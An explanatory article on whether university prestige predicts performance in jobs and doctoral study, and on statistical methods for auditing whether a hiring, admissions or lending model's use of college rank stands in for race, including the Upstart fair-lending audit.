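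Attending an Ivy Plus college instead of an average flagship public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. But in the 2023 working paper, Chetty and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant effect on average earnings rank. They found the same pattern when they applied Dale and Krueger's method to their own data. The two lines of research therefore agree fairly well about averages, and the most famous colleges mainly affect students' chances of reaching a few top positions.

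Chetty and colleagues also found that test scores and academic ratings predicted later success well, after adjusting for the college attended. According to Opportunity Insights (2023), the group behind the study, applicants with high academic ratings were 3.6 percentage points more likely to reach the top 1% than other Ivy Plus applicants; the average chance was 11.4%. Being a recruited athlete, being the child of an alumnus or having a high non-academic rating did not predict better outcomes, and sometimes predicted worse ones. These three factors accounted for the entire admissions advantage that children from the richest 1% of families had over middle-class children with the same test scores. An employer who sees only the college's name cannot tell which graduates were admitted for academic strength.

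A college's rank can also be a poor guide to how much it helps its students. Two large HBCUs in Texas, neither very selective, have above-average effects on their students' later outcomes.

### When success is partly a reward for prestige

Earnings and promotions are imperfect measures of performance because employers may award them for prestige. In the waiting-list study, for example, Chetty and colleagues defined "prestigious firms" as those that employ an unusually large share of Ivy Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages. Their list overlaps with outside rankings of hospitals and research institutions, so it isn't arbitrary, but a firm could get onto it by preferring Ivy Plus graduates. A selection model trained to predict jobs at such firms would partly learn that preference. GRADE had the same weakness more directly, because it was trained to predict a committee's own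 decisions.

*It takes more than merit* (2015) reports on a University of Colorado Boulder study of how doctoral graduates become professors. The study found that small differences in the prestige of the doctoral university had a very large effect on who got faculty jobs, larger than differences in the quality of education could explain.

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, Prominence, and the Effects of Academic Environment*, examined how much early-career computer science professors in the United States and Canada published. They compared professors with similar backgrounds who worked in departments of different prestige, and professors with similar jobs who had trained at different places. The prestige of the current department predicted later productivity, while the prestige of the doctoral university did not. Citations were related to both. A hiring committee that looked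 at publication counts ten years later might conclude that it had been right to favour graduates of famous doctoral programmes, even though their jobs had produced much of the difference.

Ratings of people's work come closer to what an employer wants to know. In the NZ Herald, Taras and colleagues describe their 2020 study, which tracked 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries as they worked in international teams on business consulting projects. The universities ranged from the top 10 to around 20,000th in Webometrics, a global ranking. Performance improved by 1.9% for every 1,000 places a university rose in the ranking. NYSSCPA (2020), the New York accountants' society, reports a difference of about 1% between universities a couple of hundred places apart, a more typical choice for a recruiter. It contrasts this with early-career salaries, which were 47% higher for graduates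 of the top ten US colleges than for graduates of ten colleges in the City University of New York.

These two percentages are not directly comparable, because a small improvement in performance is worth a lot of money in some jobs, and the salary figures also reflect differences in occupation. The projects were student work and lasted weeks rather than years. Still, a model trained on salaries would probably give much more weight to a university's name than one trained on ratings like these.

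### Completing a doctorate

*The art and science of selecting graduate students in the biomedical sciences* found that undergraduate grades and the competitiveness of the undergraduate college were the most important predictors of whether doctoral students at Boston University's medical school passed their first year. This is some of the more direct evidence that prestige can help predict performance even when grades are known. But the first year is mostly courses, so the result may be weak evidence about research performance. Similarly, an earlier review of many studies, cited in *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), found that undergraduate grades correlated with graduate grades but not with completing a PhD.

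In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (2019), Miller, Zwickl and colleagues collected records on 3,962 students who entered 24 US physics programmes between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of everyone who started a physics PhD in those years. They used logistic regression to test whether undergraduate grades, three GRE scores, race, gender, citizenship and the national rank of the doctoral programme predicted which students finished.

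Programme rank was the strongest and most consistent predictor of finishing. Students in the top third of programmes had twice the odds of finishing as those in the bottom third. If 60% finish at the lower-ranked programmes, for example, doubling the odds means 75% finish at the higher-ranked ones. An extra undergraduate grade point raised the odds by 40% for all students and 80% for US students. Scores on the GRE physics test had no statistically significant relation to finishing.

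The ranks in this study are those of the programmes students entered, not the colleges they came from, so the study gives an admissions committee no reason to award points for an applicant's undergraduate college. It is also unclear why higher-ranked programmes had better completion rates. Miller and colleagues suggest that these programmes may choose students more likely to finish, have more money to support them, or attract more determined applicants. One objection, made in a letter in Physics Today, is that the study gives readers no way to choose among such explanations.

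### Performance is visible only for the people selected

A university knows whether its own students finish, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. This leads to range restriction: if selection leaves a group with little variation on some feature, that feature will seem to predict less than it does among applicants. If u is the feature's standard deviation among those selected divided by its standard deviation among all applicants, then under standard assumptions

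correlation among those selected = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants. With r = 0.20 for prestige and half the normal spread (u = 0.5), the correlation among those selected is only about 0.10. If a firm hires from a single tier, its records contain no information at all about whether the tier matters.

Selecting applicants on several features at once can even reverse the relationship between prestige and performance among those hired. Suppose an employer hires top-tier graduates who score at least 60 on a work test but requires 80 from everyone else. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, and performance equals the test score plus 4 points for a top-tier degree. The top-tier hires average 80 on the test and the others average 90, so average performance is 84 for the top-tier hires and 90 for the others. The top-tier hires perform 6 points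 worse on average, although top-tier graduates perform 4 points better than other applicants with the same score. Adding test scores to the analysis would recover the 4-point difference, but only if the employer had kept them.

The physicist Michael Weissman made a similar argument against Miller and colleagues in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019). A student can enter a top programme with a high GRE score or with strengths that the data omit, such as research experience. Within a tier of programmes, students with low scores therefore tend to have more of those other strengths, which help them finish. This makes the test look uninformative, an effect called collider bias. Weissman also objected that range restriction and the overlap among test scores made the estimates too imprecise to show that the GRE had no predictive value. He also said that the original paper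 did not clearly distinguish between failing to find an effect and showing that none exists.

Miller and colleagues had argued that their sample covered the full range of scores among physics majors. That helps, but scores that cover the full range can still be less spread out among students than among applicants. In their published *Response to comment* (2020), they replaced the tiers with a separate adjustment for each programme and got much the same result for the physics test. This only partly answers the complaint about tiers, because the new model still largely compares students with others in their own programme.

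The dispute is about the GRE, but the same problem affects undergraduate prestige. If a committee admits applicants from little-known colleges only when the rest of their files are outstanding, those students may finish as often as anyone else, but this would not show that typical applicants from those colleges would do equally well. Range restriction tends to make prestige look less useful than it is, while measuring performance by pay and promotion can make it look more useful. An employer with both problems may not know whether its estimate is too high or too low.

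### Does an elite degree bring equal returns?

*Discrimination in the credential society* (Gaddis, 2015) tested how employers respond to race and college selectivity together. Gaddis sent about 1,000 applications from invented graduates to real US job advertisements and measured the share that drew a response from employers. Names such as DaQuan and Charlie indicated race, and the graduates had attended either an elite university, such as Harvard, or a less selective public one.

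| Applicant's university | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 18% | 13% |
| Less selective | 11% | 7% |

An elite degree raised the response rate by 6 or 7 percentage points for both Black and white applicants. The gain was proportionally larger for Black applicants, whose rate almost doubled. But the gap between the groups remained, and Black applicants from elite universities received responses only slightly more often than white applicants from less selective ones.

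Employers also contacted Black applicants about jobs with listed salaries averaging about $3,000 less than those for white applicants. An elite degree raised the listed salary by about $2,600. Because the applications were invented, the applicants' real abilities cannot explain these differences.

The experiment may help explain why Dale and Krueger found larger returns for Black and Hispanic students. An employer who doubts a Black applicant's ability might find an elite degree especially reassuring, although the earnings data cannot confirm this. The experiment also suggests a problem with scoring colleges by their graduates' salaries. If employers offer Black graduates lower-paid jobs, the average salary for a college with many Black graduates will be lower than its teaching or its students' ability would justify. A model using that average would give later applicants from the college,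 including white graduates, lower scores because of the employers' discrimination.

### What a selector loses by dropping rank

How much accuracy a model loses when prestige is removed depends mostly on its other inputs. Suppose prestige has a correlation of 0.2 with performance, and an employer selects the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted performance. The table gives the average performance of those selected, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

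| Other evidence | With prestige | Without prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Grades (correlation of 0.2 with performance and with prestige) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Test (correlation of 0.4 with performance and with prestige) | 0.563 | 0.560 |

When prestige is the only evidence available, using it is clearly better than choosing at random. When grades are the only other evidence, dropping prestige loses over a fifth of the benefit from selection. With the better test, dropping it loses 0.003 standard deviations, a difference that would be hard to notice, so using prestige could be hard to defend as a business necessity. Real correlations will differ from these, and an employer would need performance data to estimate its own.

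Removing prestige also changes the weights on whatever remains. In the last row, the weight on the test rises from 0.38 to 0.40 because the test takes over some of the information that prestige carried. This is the omitted-variable formula again, and it determines what happens to a racial gap:

reduction in gap = weight on prestige × (group difference in prestige − r_pt × group difference in test scores)

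Dropping prestige narrows the gap in predicted performance between two groups only if they differ more on prestige than their test scores would predict. If the groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations on the test and 0.5 on prestige, dropping prestige narrows the gap slightly, from 0.329 to 0.320. If they differ by the same amount on the test but only 0.2 on prestige, dropping prestige widens the gap from 0.314 to 0.320.

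When prestige is removed from a model, the features that gain weight may have larger racial differences than prestige does. Miller and colleagues report that about a quarter of US physics programmes advertised a minimum score of around 700 on the GRE physics test. Black people made up 1.8% of American test takers but 0.6% of those who scored above 700, while the Hispanic share fell from 6.2% to 4.1%. A physics department that stopped considering applicants' colleges and applied such a cut-off more strictly could easily admit fewer Black students.

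Most students from underrepresented minorities earn their degrees at public universities, which give grades about a third of a letter lower than private universities do. A fixed grade threshold therefore favours graduates of private universities. *Undergraduate GPA does not predict success in PhD programs*, a study of master's students at two minority-serving institutions, argues that grades can also reflect how much paid work a student had to do while studying.

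### Doctoral programmes that dropped the GRE

Many US doctoral programmes have stopped requiring the GRE in recent years, partly in the hope of admitting more diverse students. The formula for added information suggests that this could make prestige count for more in admissions. In the example with a test, removing the test and refitting the model would raise the weight on prestige from 0.05 to 0.20. A human committee might make a similar adjustment without calculating anything.

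Kim, Bastedo and colleagues (2025), in *GRE-Optional Policies in PhD Admissions*, studied 182,638 applications to 117 programmes at the University of Michigan from 2009 to 2020. Programmes dropped the GRE requirement in different years, and 39 of 109 had done so by 2020. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each of these programmes with the change over the same period in programmes that kept the requirement. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

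| Estimated effect of dropping the requirement | Admitted applicants | Students who enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Share from underrepresented minorities | −7.5 points (−16.7 to +1.7) | +2.2 points (−5.4 to +9.8) |
| Average undergraduate grade (4-point scale) | +0.17 (−0.01 to +0.36) | +0.21 (−0.04 to +0.46) |

Neither the minority share nor the average grade clearly changed overall, though the minority share of admitted applicants fell significantly in the year after programmes dropped the test. The intervals are wide enough to include substantial effects on the minority share in either direction. Kim and colleagues suggest the rise in grades may mean that professors relied on conventional measures when they lost a familiar one.

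They expected professors to rely more on undergraduate prestige as well, for the same reason, but did not measure this, so it is unknown whether dropping the GRE made Michigan's committees more dependent on applicants' colleges. The same method could test this because the university's records include each applicant's undergraduate institution. The test would compare the colleges of admitted students before and after the change, adjusting for changes in who applied.

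The effect might not be large. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in a department of epidemiology and biostatistics, in which professors rated applications similarly whether or not they could see GRE scores. Earlier research on undergraduate admissions also suggests that colleges can infer much of the information in a missing test score from the rest of the application. In graduate admissions, the applicant's college could be one source of that information.

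### Replacing rank with better evidence

A sample of an applicant's work can reduce the need to rely on prestige because it measures something closer to the job. A good programming exercise or writing task could narrow the difference in predicted performance between applicants with equal scores from different schools, as the second test did in the earlier shrinkage example. But these tasks take time to set and mark, and groups may differ on them too, so a selector would have to check the results as with any other test.

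A selector could also judge applicants by their standing within their own university:

relative standing = (applicant's grade − university average) / standard deviation within the university

Measuring students by their standing relative to others at their university removes differences between universities entirely, including differences in how strictly they mark. Any racial gap that remains comes from differences among students at the same university. But this measure also treats the best student at every university alike. In the shrinkage example, the applicant from the lower-scoring school was 25 points above that school's average, while the other applicant was only 5 points above theirs, yet the first had the lower estimated ability. Relative standing alone would put them in the wrong order on average, so it works better as one feature among several.

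*Rubric-based holistic review* (2021) proposes that physics departments score every applicant against the same written criteria, which makes it harder for a famous college's name to influence the whole assessment. Kim and colleagues point to a more ambitious approach, the Fisk-Vanderbilt bridge programme, in which students take a master's degree at Fisk, an HBCU in Nashville, while doing research and coursework that prepare them for a doctorate. By the time they apply, professors at Vanderbilt, the partner university, have direct evidence of their research ability and much less reason to rely on the name of their undergraduate college.

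## How can an auditor tell whether a ranking stands in for race?

An employer can defend a weight on university rank if rank predicts performance beyond the other evidence in an application. An auditor usually starts with only a list of applicants, the model's decisions and perhaps each applicant's race. With those records, the auditor can show that outcomes differ between groups, that rank carries information about race, or that the model depends on rank. But a valid measure of skill could produce all of these results, so they don't establish that rank is standing in for race. To establish that, the auditor also needs performance data and has to decide which applicants to compare.

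### Comparing selection rates

The simplest test compares selection rates across racial groups, so it requires only each applicant's race and the model's decision. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the model that uses only university tier selects 22% of group A and 14% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.64. This is below the 0.8 guideline that US employment regulators have used since 1978, which auditors call the four-fifths rule.

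A low ratio can occur by chance, so auditors also compare the gap with the variation that luck alone would produce:

z = gap in selection rates / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here p is the overall selection rate, and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. In the pool, the denominator is 3.2 percentage points, so the 8-point gap gives a z of 2.5. A gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Auditors commonly treat a z above 2 as statistically significant.

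| Applicants | Group A rate | Group B rate | Adverse impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 14% | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 14% | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 20.4% | 19.6% | 0.96 | 2.5 |

An auditor should report both the ratio and the statistical significance of the gap, because the two can disagree. A ratio of 0.64 is not significant with 500 applicants, but a gap of less than one point is significant with 100,000.

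Selection rates don't show why a gap exists, and they can miss problems. If a model rejected all 12 graduates of the pool's HBCU and treated everyone else alike, the ratio would be 0.96. Selection rates can also hide a penalty based on rank if another feature, such as longer work experience, favours the penalised group. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) raises another objection to tests based only on outcomes, which is that equal approval rates would not reveal whether a model predicts less accurately for one group than for another.

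### Predicting race from rank

An auditor who cannot see the model can still examine its inputs. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed training a separate program to predict race from the other features. If even a good program fails, a model that uses those features should have trouble treating the groups very differently. They measured failure with the balanced error rate:

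balanced error rate = (share of group A misclassified + share of group B misclassified) / 2

The balanced error rate averages the two groups' error rates, so both groups count equally whatever their size. Suppose the program guesses A for everyone in the pool from a top-tier university and B for everyone else. It misclassifies 560 of the 800 people in group A (70%) and 20 of the 200 in group B (10%), so its balanced error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Ordinary accuracy would hide this improvement over chance, because the program is right for only 42% of applicants, while guessing A every time is right for 80%.

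The lowest balanced error rate achievable with a set of features also determines the largest gap in selection rates that any rule using those features could produce, which is 1 − 2 × that error rate. For tier, the largest gap is 20 points, which occurs if an employer takes everyone from the top tier and nobody else, selecting 30% of one group and 10% of the other.

Feldman and colleagues used this connection to certify data sets. If a model selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and has an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 or lower, it must be possible to predict race with a balanced error rate of at most

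1/2 − β/8

For β = 0.14, the limit is an error rate of 48.25%. If the auditor's best program for predicting race has a higher error rate than that, the auditor can rule out a ratio below 0.8 at this selection rate. Predicting race from tier gives an error rate of 40%, so the auditor cannot rule out such a ratio for tier. The auditor needs a good program, because a poor one would make the features look safer than they are.

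The certificate is least useful for very selective employers and degree programmes. If a programme admits 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the ratio of admission rates is 0.5, yet predicting race from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a model can have a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 50% and still have a ratio below any chosen limit.

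A low balanced error rate when predicting race from university rank is only weak evidence that a model uses rank as a substitute for race. The model may give rank no weight, and even a direct test of skill can predict race if the groups had unequal schooling. A high error rate can sometimes rule out a feature as a proxy.

### Retraining without rank

An auditor with access to the training data can refit the model without rank and compare the two versions on applicants who were not in that data. If the gap between groups narrows and accuracy barely changes, the employer has little reason to keep rank. A large loss of accuracy suggests that rank helped the model predict its target. If that target is past decisions, however, rank may only be capturing a committee's preference for famous universities.

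A small change in the gap is harder to interpret. When rank is removed, other features can take over its weight, as the omitted-variable formula predicts, and the earlier example with test scores showed that dropping prestige can even widen a gap. If a model uses several versions of the same information, such as rank, tier and graduates' salaries, deleting one may change almost nothing, so the auditor has to remove them together.

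*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that if two models predict equally well, an institution should use the one whose features have the weakest total power as proxies. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how close the models' accuracy must be to count as equal.

An auditor can learn more by fitting one model to group A alone and another to group B alone, each with and without rank. Within a single group, rank cannot improve predictions by indicating which group an applicant belongs to. If rank improves neither model's predictions, its value in a model trained on both groups probably came from its correlation with race. If it improves both, it also carries other information, though that could still be a committee's preference for famous universities, which would affect applicants from both groups.

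### The input accountability test

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues base a stricter test on a 1977 US Supreme Court case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. A prison had set a minimum height and weight for guards because it needed strong people. Height does predict strength, but the rule turned away women who were strong enough and accepted some tall men who weren't, so the proxy's errors fell mainly on women.

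Their input accountability test splits a feature into a part that the target explains and a leftover part, then checks whether the leftover is related to race. For university rank, the two steps are:

rank = c + α × target + leftover

leftover = d + β × race + noise

Rank passes if β does not differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The first regression predicts rank from performance, instead of the usual performance from rank, so the auditor is checking whether one group has better-ranked degrees among applicants who perform equally well.

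To try this on the pool, suppose that 36% of top-tier applicants and 20% of the others would perform well, whatever their group, the same 16-point difference as in the earlier example. The table shows how many applicants of each kind went to a top-tier university.

| | Would perform well | Would not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 43.5% | 25.5% | 30% |
| Group B | 16.7% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Both groups | 38.7% | 21.9% | 26% |

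Good performers are 16.8 points more likely than others to have a top-tier degree, so α is 0.168. The groups differ by only 3.2 points in how many would perform well. Performance therefore explains very little of the difference in tier:

leftover gap = gap in tier − α × gap in performance = 20 − 0.168 × 3.2 = 19.5 points

University tier fails badly in this example because good performers in group B seldom have a top-tier degree. It fails even though top-tier graduates perform better and, within each tier, the two groups perform equally well.

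The same conflict arose when two applicants from different schools had equal test scores, and Bartlett and colleagues give priority to comparing people of equal ability. On their test, almost any weak predictor will fail if the groups differ on it much more than they differ in performance. A weak predictor can still pass if its errors fall evenly on both groups. In their version of the prison case, a measure of muscle mass passes because its errors in each direction affect one man and one woman.

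Bartlett and colleagues would exclude any feature that fails the test. They accept that this loses some accuracy, but argue that it gives employers a reason to look for more direct measures, such as a strength test. A work sample could serve the same purpose in hiring.

A feature can pass the test and still be part of an unfair rule. If guards need a strength of 60 but the prison requires 80, a perfect measure of strength will pass, but the cut-off will still exclude qualified women. The auditor therefore has to examine the cut-off separately. Bartlett and colleagues also warn that in very large data sets a trivial correlation will be statistically significant, so the auditor has to consider the size of β as well as its p-value.

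### Estimating with race, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor's method for removing proxy effects can also serve as a test. The auditor first includes race in the regression:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × tier + b₂ × race + error

To make predictions, the auditor then gives everyone the same value for race, usually the average:

prediction = b₀ + b₁ × tier + b₂ × average of race

Race is coded as 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and its average in the pool is 0.2. Adding race to the model lowers the weight on tier, and the size of that drop measures how much of the original weight came from leaving race out.

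The table applies this to the committee described earlier, which overvalued famous universities and was also 10 points less favourable to group B within each tier.

| Target | Weight on tier without race | Weight with race included | Gap between groups after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's decisions | 40.0 points | 38.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Job performance | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 3.2 points |

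When the target is performance, tier passes this test completely, although it failed the input accountability test on the same data. It passes because Pope and Sydnor's method compares people from the same tier, who perform equally well. When the target is the committee's decisions, the method removes the 1.7 points that came from omitted race but leaves the 22.3 points of favouritism. For graduates of the HBCU in the pool, it would remove the whole 5.6-point penalty that omitted race could cause.

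Bartlett and colleagues object that averaging may barely reduce the bias in the final decisions, as happens here with the committee. They add that assigning everyone an average race introduces prediction errors, which can affect qualified members of the protected group. They cite work by Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho suggesting that these errors are a particular problem in common machine-learning models. In a linear model, the method is still an easy and useful check for one specific fault.

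### Features that are both associated and influential

Anupam Datta and colleagues define proxy use as occurring when a calculation inside a model is associated with a protected characteristic, such as race, and also influences the model's output. Both conditions are necessary because a model may contain a feature closely related to race without using it, or depend heavily on a feature unrelated to race.

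For a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, they measured influence by swapping values between people:

influence = chance that the decision changes when the component takes a random other person's value

If an employer selects everyone from the top tier and nobody else, a swap changes the decision whenever only one of the two people comes from the top tier. The chance of that in the pool is 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38%. GRADE made similar substitutions to find each applicant's strongest and weakest attributes.

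Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to models that add up points. A component, P, can be any feature's contribution to the score, part of that contribution, or a sum of several such parts. They measured

association = (correlation between P and race)²

influence = variance of P / variance of the whole score

The earlier point-scoring model gave 10 points for a top-tier university, 5 per grade point and 2 per year of experience. If group B averaged 3.25 years of experience instead of 2.5, its advantage on experience would exactly cancel its disadvantages on grades and tier, and a comparison of average scores would find no difference between the groups. But if grades have a standard deviation of 0.4 and experience one of 2 years, tier still accounts for about half the variance in scores, and its association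 with race is about 0.033. Experience has an association of about 0.06, in favour of group B, so an auditor would probably flag both tier and experience.

The example also shows a difficulty with thresholds. An auditor who set the limit for association at 0.05 would not call tier a proxy, because its association is only 0.033. Yet with that same association, the tier-only model has an adverse impact ratio of 0.64. Yeom and colleagues let the user choose the thresholds for association and influence.

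An auditor needs to check mixtures of features as well as single features, because a mixture such as 70% of one feature's contribution and all of another's may be a stronger proxy than either. Yeom and colleagues search all such mixtures with an optimisation program. A fast version of the search can rule out proxies but may raise false alarms. Their method also lets the auditor exempt a feature that the employer has justified, then search for proxies that do not depend on it. In one of their two policing data sets, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker than the strongest overall, which suggests that a single feature accounted for most of the problem. An auditor could exempt university rank in the same way to find out whether anything else in the model stands in for race.

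Software can find the component, but a person still has to decide whether the exemption is justified. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy discrimination as proxy use that a human judge considers inappropriate.

### Which causal paths are acceptable?

Causal definitions of discrimination use a diagram of which variables affect which others. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed two such definitions in 2017. One of them, unresolved discrimination, depends on a judgment about each variable, which is called "resolving" if people accept that race may influence a decision through it. A model shows unresolved discrimination if race affects the decision along any path that no resolving variable blocks.

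Their other definition concerns variables that people do not accept, which they call proxies. A model avoids proxy discrimination if changing the proxy, with nothing else about the person altered directly, would leave the chance of selection the same:

P(selected | do(tier = top)) = P(selected | do(tier = other))

"Do" means the auditor sets the value, as in an experiment, instead of comparing people who already differ. CV experiments that change only the college come close to this.

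Suppose that race affects which university applicants attend, and that university alone determines the model's decision. For the same data and model, the verdict then depends entirely on whether university is a legitimate path for race to affect the decision. If university is accepted as a resolving variable, the model shows no unresolved discrimination, since race affects the decision only through university. If university is treated as a proxy, the model discriminates, because moving an applicant to the top tier raises the chance of selection from 10% to 50%.

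Many people would accept part of the path. They might think it fair for a model to reward good academic preparation but not a family's ability to pay for a famous college. The auditor would then need to separate those influences, but application files seldom include enough about family wealth or early schooling to do so. A causal analysis also requires a correct diagram. Yeom and colleagues avoid that requirement by treating any association with race as suspect, but their approach flags some associations that have innocent causes.

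### When the target is biased

A flawed target can mislead nearly all these tests. Bartlett and colleagues describe the problem with a simple equation:

recorded target = true target + measurement error

If the error in a measure of performance is related to race, the input accountability test treats that error as part of genuine performance. For example, a health insurer's algorithm used the cost of care to measure how sick patients were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs for the same illness, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers discovered this only because they also had data on the patients' actual health.

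Past admissions decisions are an especially poor target for testing rank. The table shows the input accountability test repeated on the pool with each of three targets.

| Target | Tier gap that the target explains | Leftover gap |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.5 points | 19.5 points |
| Decisions of a committee that takes 50% of the top tier and 10% of the rest | 3.8 points | 16.2 points |
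| Decisions of a committee that takes only the top tier | 20 points | 0 points |

The more a committee relied on tier, the better tier does on the test. If the committee admitted every top-tier applicant and nobody else, tier matches the target exactly and passes. An auditor can reduce this risk by repeating the test with several targets, such as degree completion and ratings from examiners who do not know where a student studied before. But employers and universities have performance data only for the people they selected, so range restriction distorts the results.

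A biased target cannot affect a comparison of selection rates, because the comparison does not use a target. An auditor can still distort the comparison by controlling for too much, which Jung and colleagues described as included-variable bias. In the pool, holding tier constant would hide the tier-only model's entire gap. Without any controls, though, the raw gap may partly reflect real differences in qualifications. It is best to report the raw gap first, then show how it changes with each added control.

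### Missing race data and small numbers

Many employers and lenders do not record race, so auditors have to infer it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from how common their surname is in each group and the racial makeup of their neighbourhood. If the estimate is 50% Black and 50% white, the auditor can count the person as half a member of each group.

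Mistakes in inferred race tend to make gaps in selection rates look smaller. Suppose the method labels 10% of group A as B and 40% of group B as A, and that these mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. The recorded selection rates would be 21.2% for A and 17.2% for B, and the adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.81, just above the four-fifths guideline.

The mistakes may also be related to selection, because where people live is linked to their income and schooling. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) measured the effect in Los Angeles mortgage data that recorded applicants' actual race. The usual weighting method was typically off by 10.6 percentage points on the Black-white adverse impact ratio. An error of that size could make a true ratio of 0.85 look like 0.74 or 0.96. A new method that used surnames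 and accounted for income cut the error to 2.2 points.

Even with perfect race data, an auditor can't test most universities separately because they have too few applicants. The HBCU in the pool has 12 applicants, and at the overall selection rate about two would get a place. If the model rejected all 12, the result would still not be significant at the usual 5% level, because chance alone would produce it 6.5% of the time. GRADE's training data had about two applicants per university. An auditor can combine similar colleges, for example all HBCUs, or run the same applications through the model with different college names. Changing the names requires access to the model but not many real applicants.

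### The Upstart audit

Upstart is a US lending platform whose model uses borrowers' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, reported that graduates of HBCUs and Hispanic-serving colleges were paying more for loans than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but agreed to an independent audit. Relman Colfax, a law firm working with statisticians, published four reports between 2021 and 2024. The case concerns credit, but Upstart's model gives each borrower's college a number, much like a school score in admissions.

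Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admissions test scores to grouping them by graduates' median income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group, so that the average for these colleges equaled the average for all others. Suppose graduates' incomes average $40,000 at the minority-serving colleges and $50,000 at the rest. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

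The adjustment removes the average difference between the two kinds of college, including any part that came from discrimination by employers. It does not help Black borrowers who attended other colleges. Only about three quarters of HBCU students are Black, so some HBCUs must fall below the 80% line. The auditors did not test how the changes affected the model's results.

Relman Colfax relied on Upstart's estimates of borrowers' race, which were based on surnames and addresses. The auditors treated an approval gap as large enough to matter if it was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. They chose this limit over the looser 0.80 partly because developers can adjust an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely. Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90 in early 2021, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending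 Model* (2022) found the same in later data. Gaps in interest rates were all below the auditors' limit of 0.30 standard deviations.

The auditors then tested for proxies by trying to predict borrowers' race from the model's inputs. They scored each attempt with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members that the program finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Guessing from the groups' overall shares scored 0.434. Two programs that used all of Upstart's variables scored 0.495 and 0.480, and the auditors considered this improvement too small to matter.

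They also calculated each variable's information value, a measure of how differently two groups are spread across its categories:

information value = sum over categories of (share of A − share of B) × ln(share of A / share of B)

Every variable scored below 0.1, and the auditors would have investigated any above 0.3. They concluded that individual inputs were unlikely to be proxies for race.

That conclusion is narrow. In the invented pool, university tier has an information value of 0.27, which would pass the 0.3 limit, yet a model that uses only tier has an adverse impact ratio of 0.64. Upstart's variables scored much lower than 0.27, but many weak associations can add up. When the auditors condensed the variables into uncorrelated combinations, they had to remove about 200 of the combinations that best predicted race before the program could predict race no better than chance. They also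 acknowledged that the model could combine inputs internally in ways their test would miss.

The results were very different for age, where Upstart's variables raised the F1 score for identifying borrowers aged 62 or over from 0.062 to as much as 0.557. The auditors therefore retrained the model on older and younger borrowers separately. Removing the age-related variables, including year of graduation, made a small but statistically significant difference within at least one of the groups, so those variables were not acting solely as proxies for age. The auditors never ran the equivalent test for race because no variable had stood out.

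### How much accuracy should a fairer model give up?

Relman Colfax also retrained Upstart's model on many combinations of variables, looking for versions that would approve more Black applicants and predict almost as accurately.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | 0.90 or above |
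| Loans that applicants would accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The original model's error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The auditors reasoned that an alternative within that range would serve Upstart's business about as well, so they favoured Model 2. Upstart had updated its model before the auditors finished, and they recommended that it apply the same standard to later versions.

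Upstart adopted most of the auditors' other recommendations but refused this one, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart preferred to measure the difference between two models directly, which can detect small losses of accuracy that the auditors' wider range would ignore. In a joint statement at the end of the audit, Upstart maintained that the auditors' alternative would reduce accuracy too much. It offered its own alternative, which the auditors did not validate.

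Upstart's objection has some force, since investors would notice a 3.6% fall in profit. But that estimate assumes the original model's predictions were correct, and it leaves out what lenders would have earned from people the model wrongly rejected. In another experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as its training data but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The auditors interpreted this cautiously because they had used some of the later data to choose the fairer model's variables. They also noted that a developer who insists on exactly equal accuracy may never adopt a fairer model, because the original was built to maximize accuracy.

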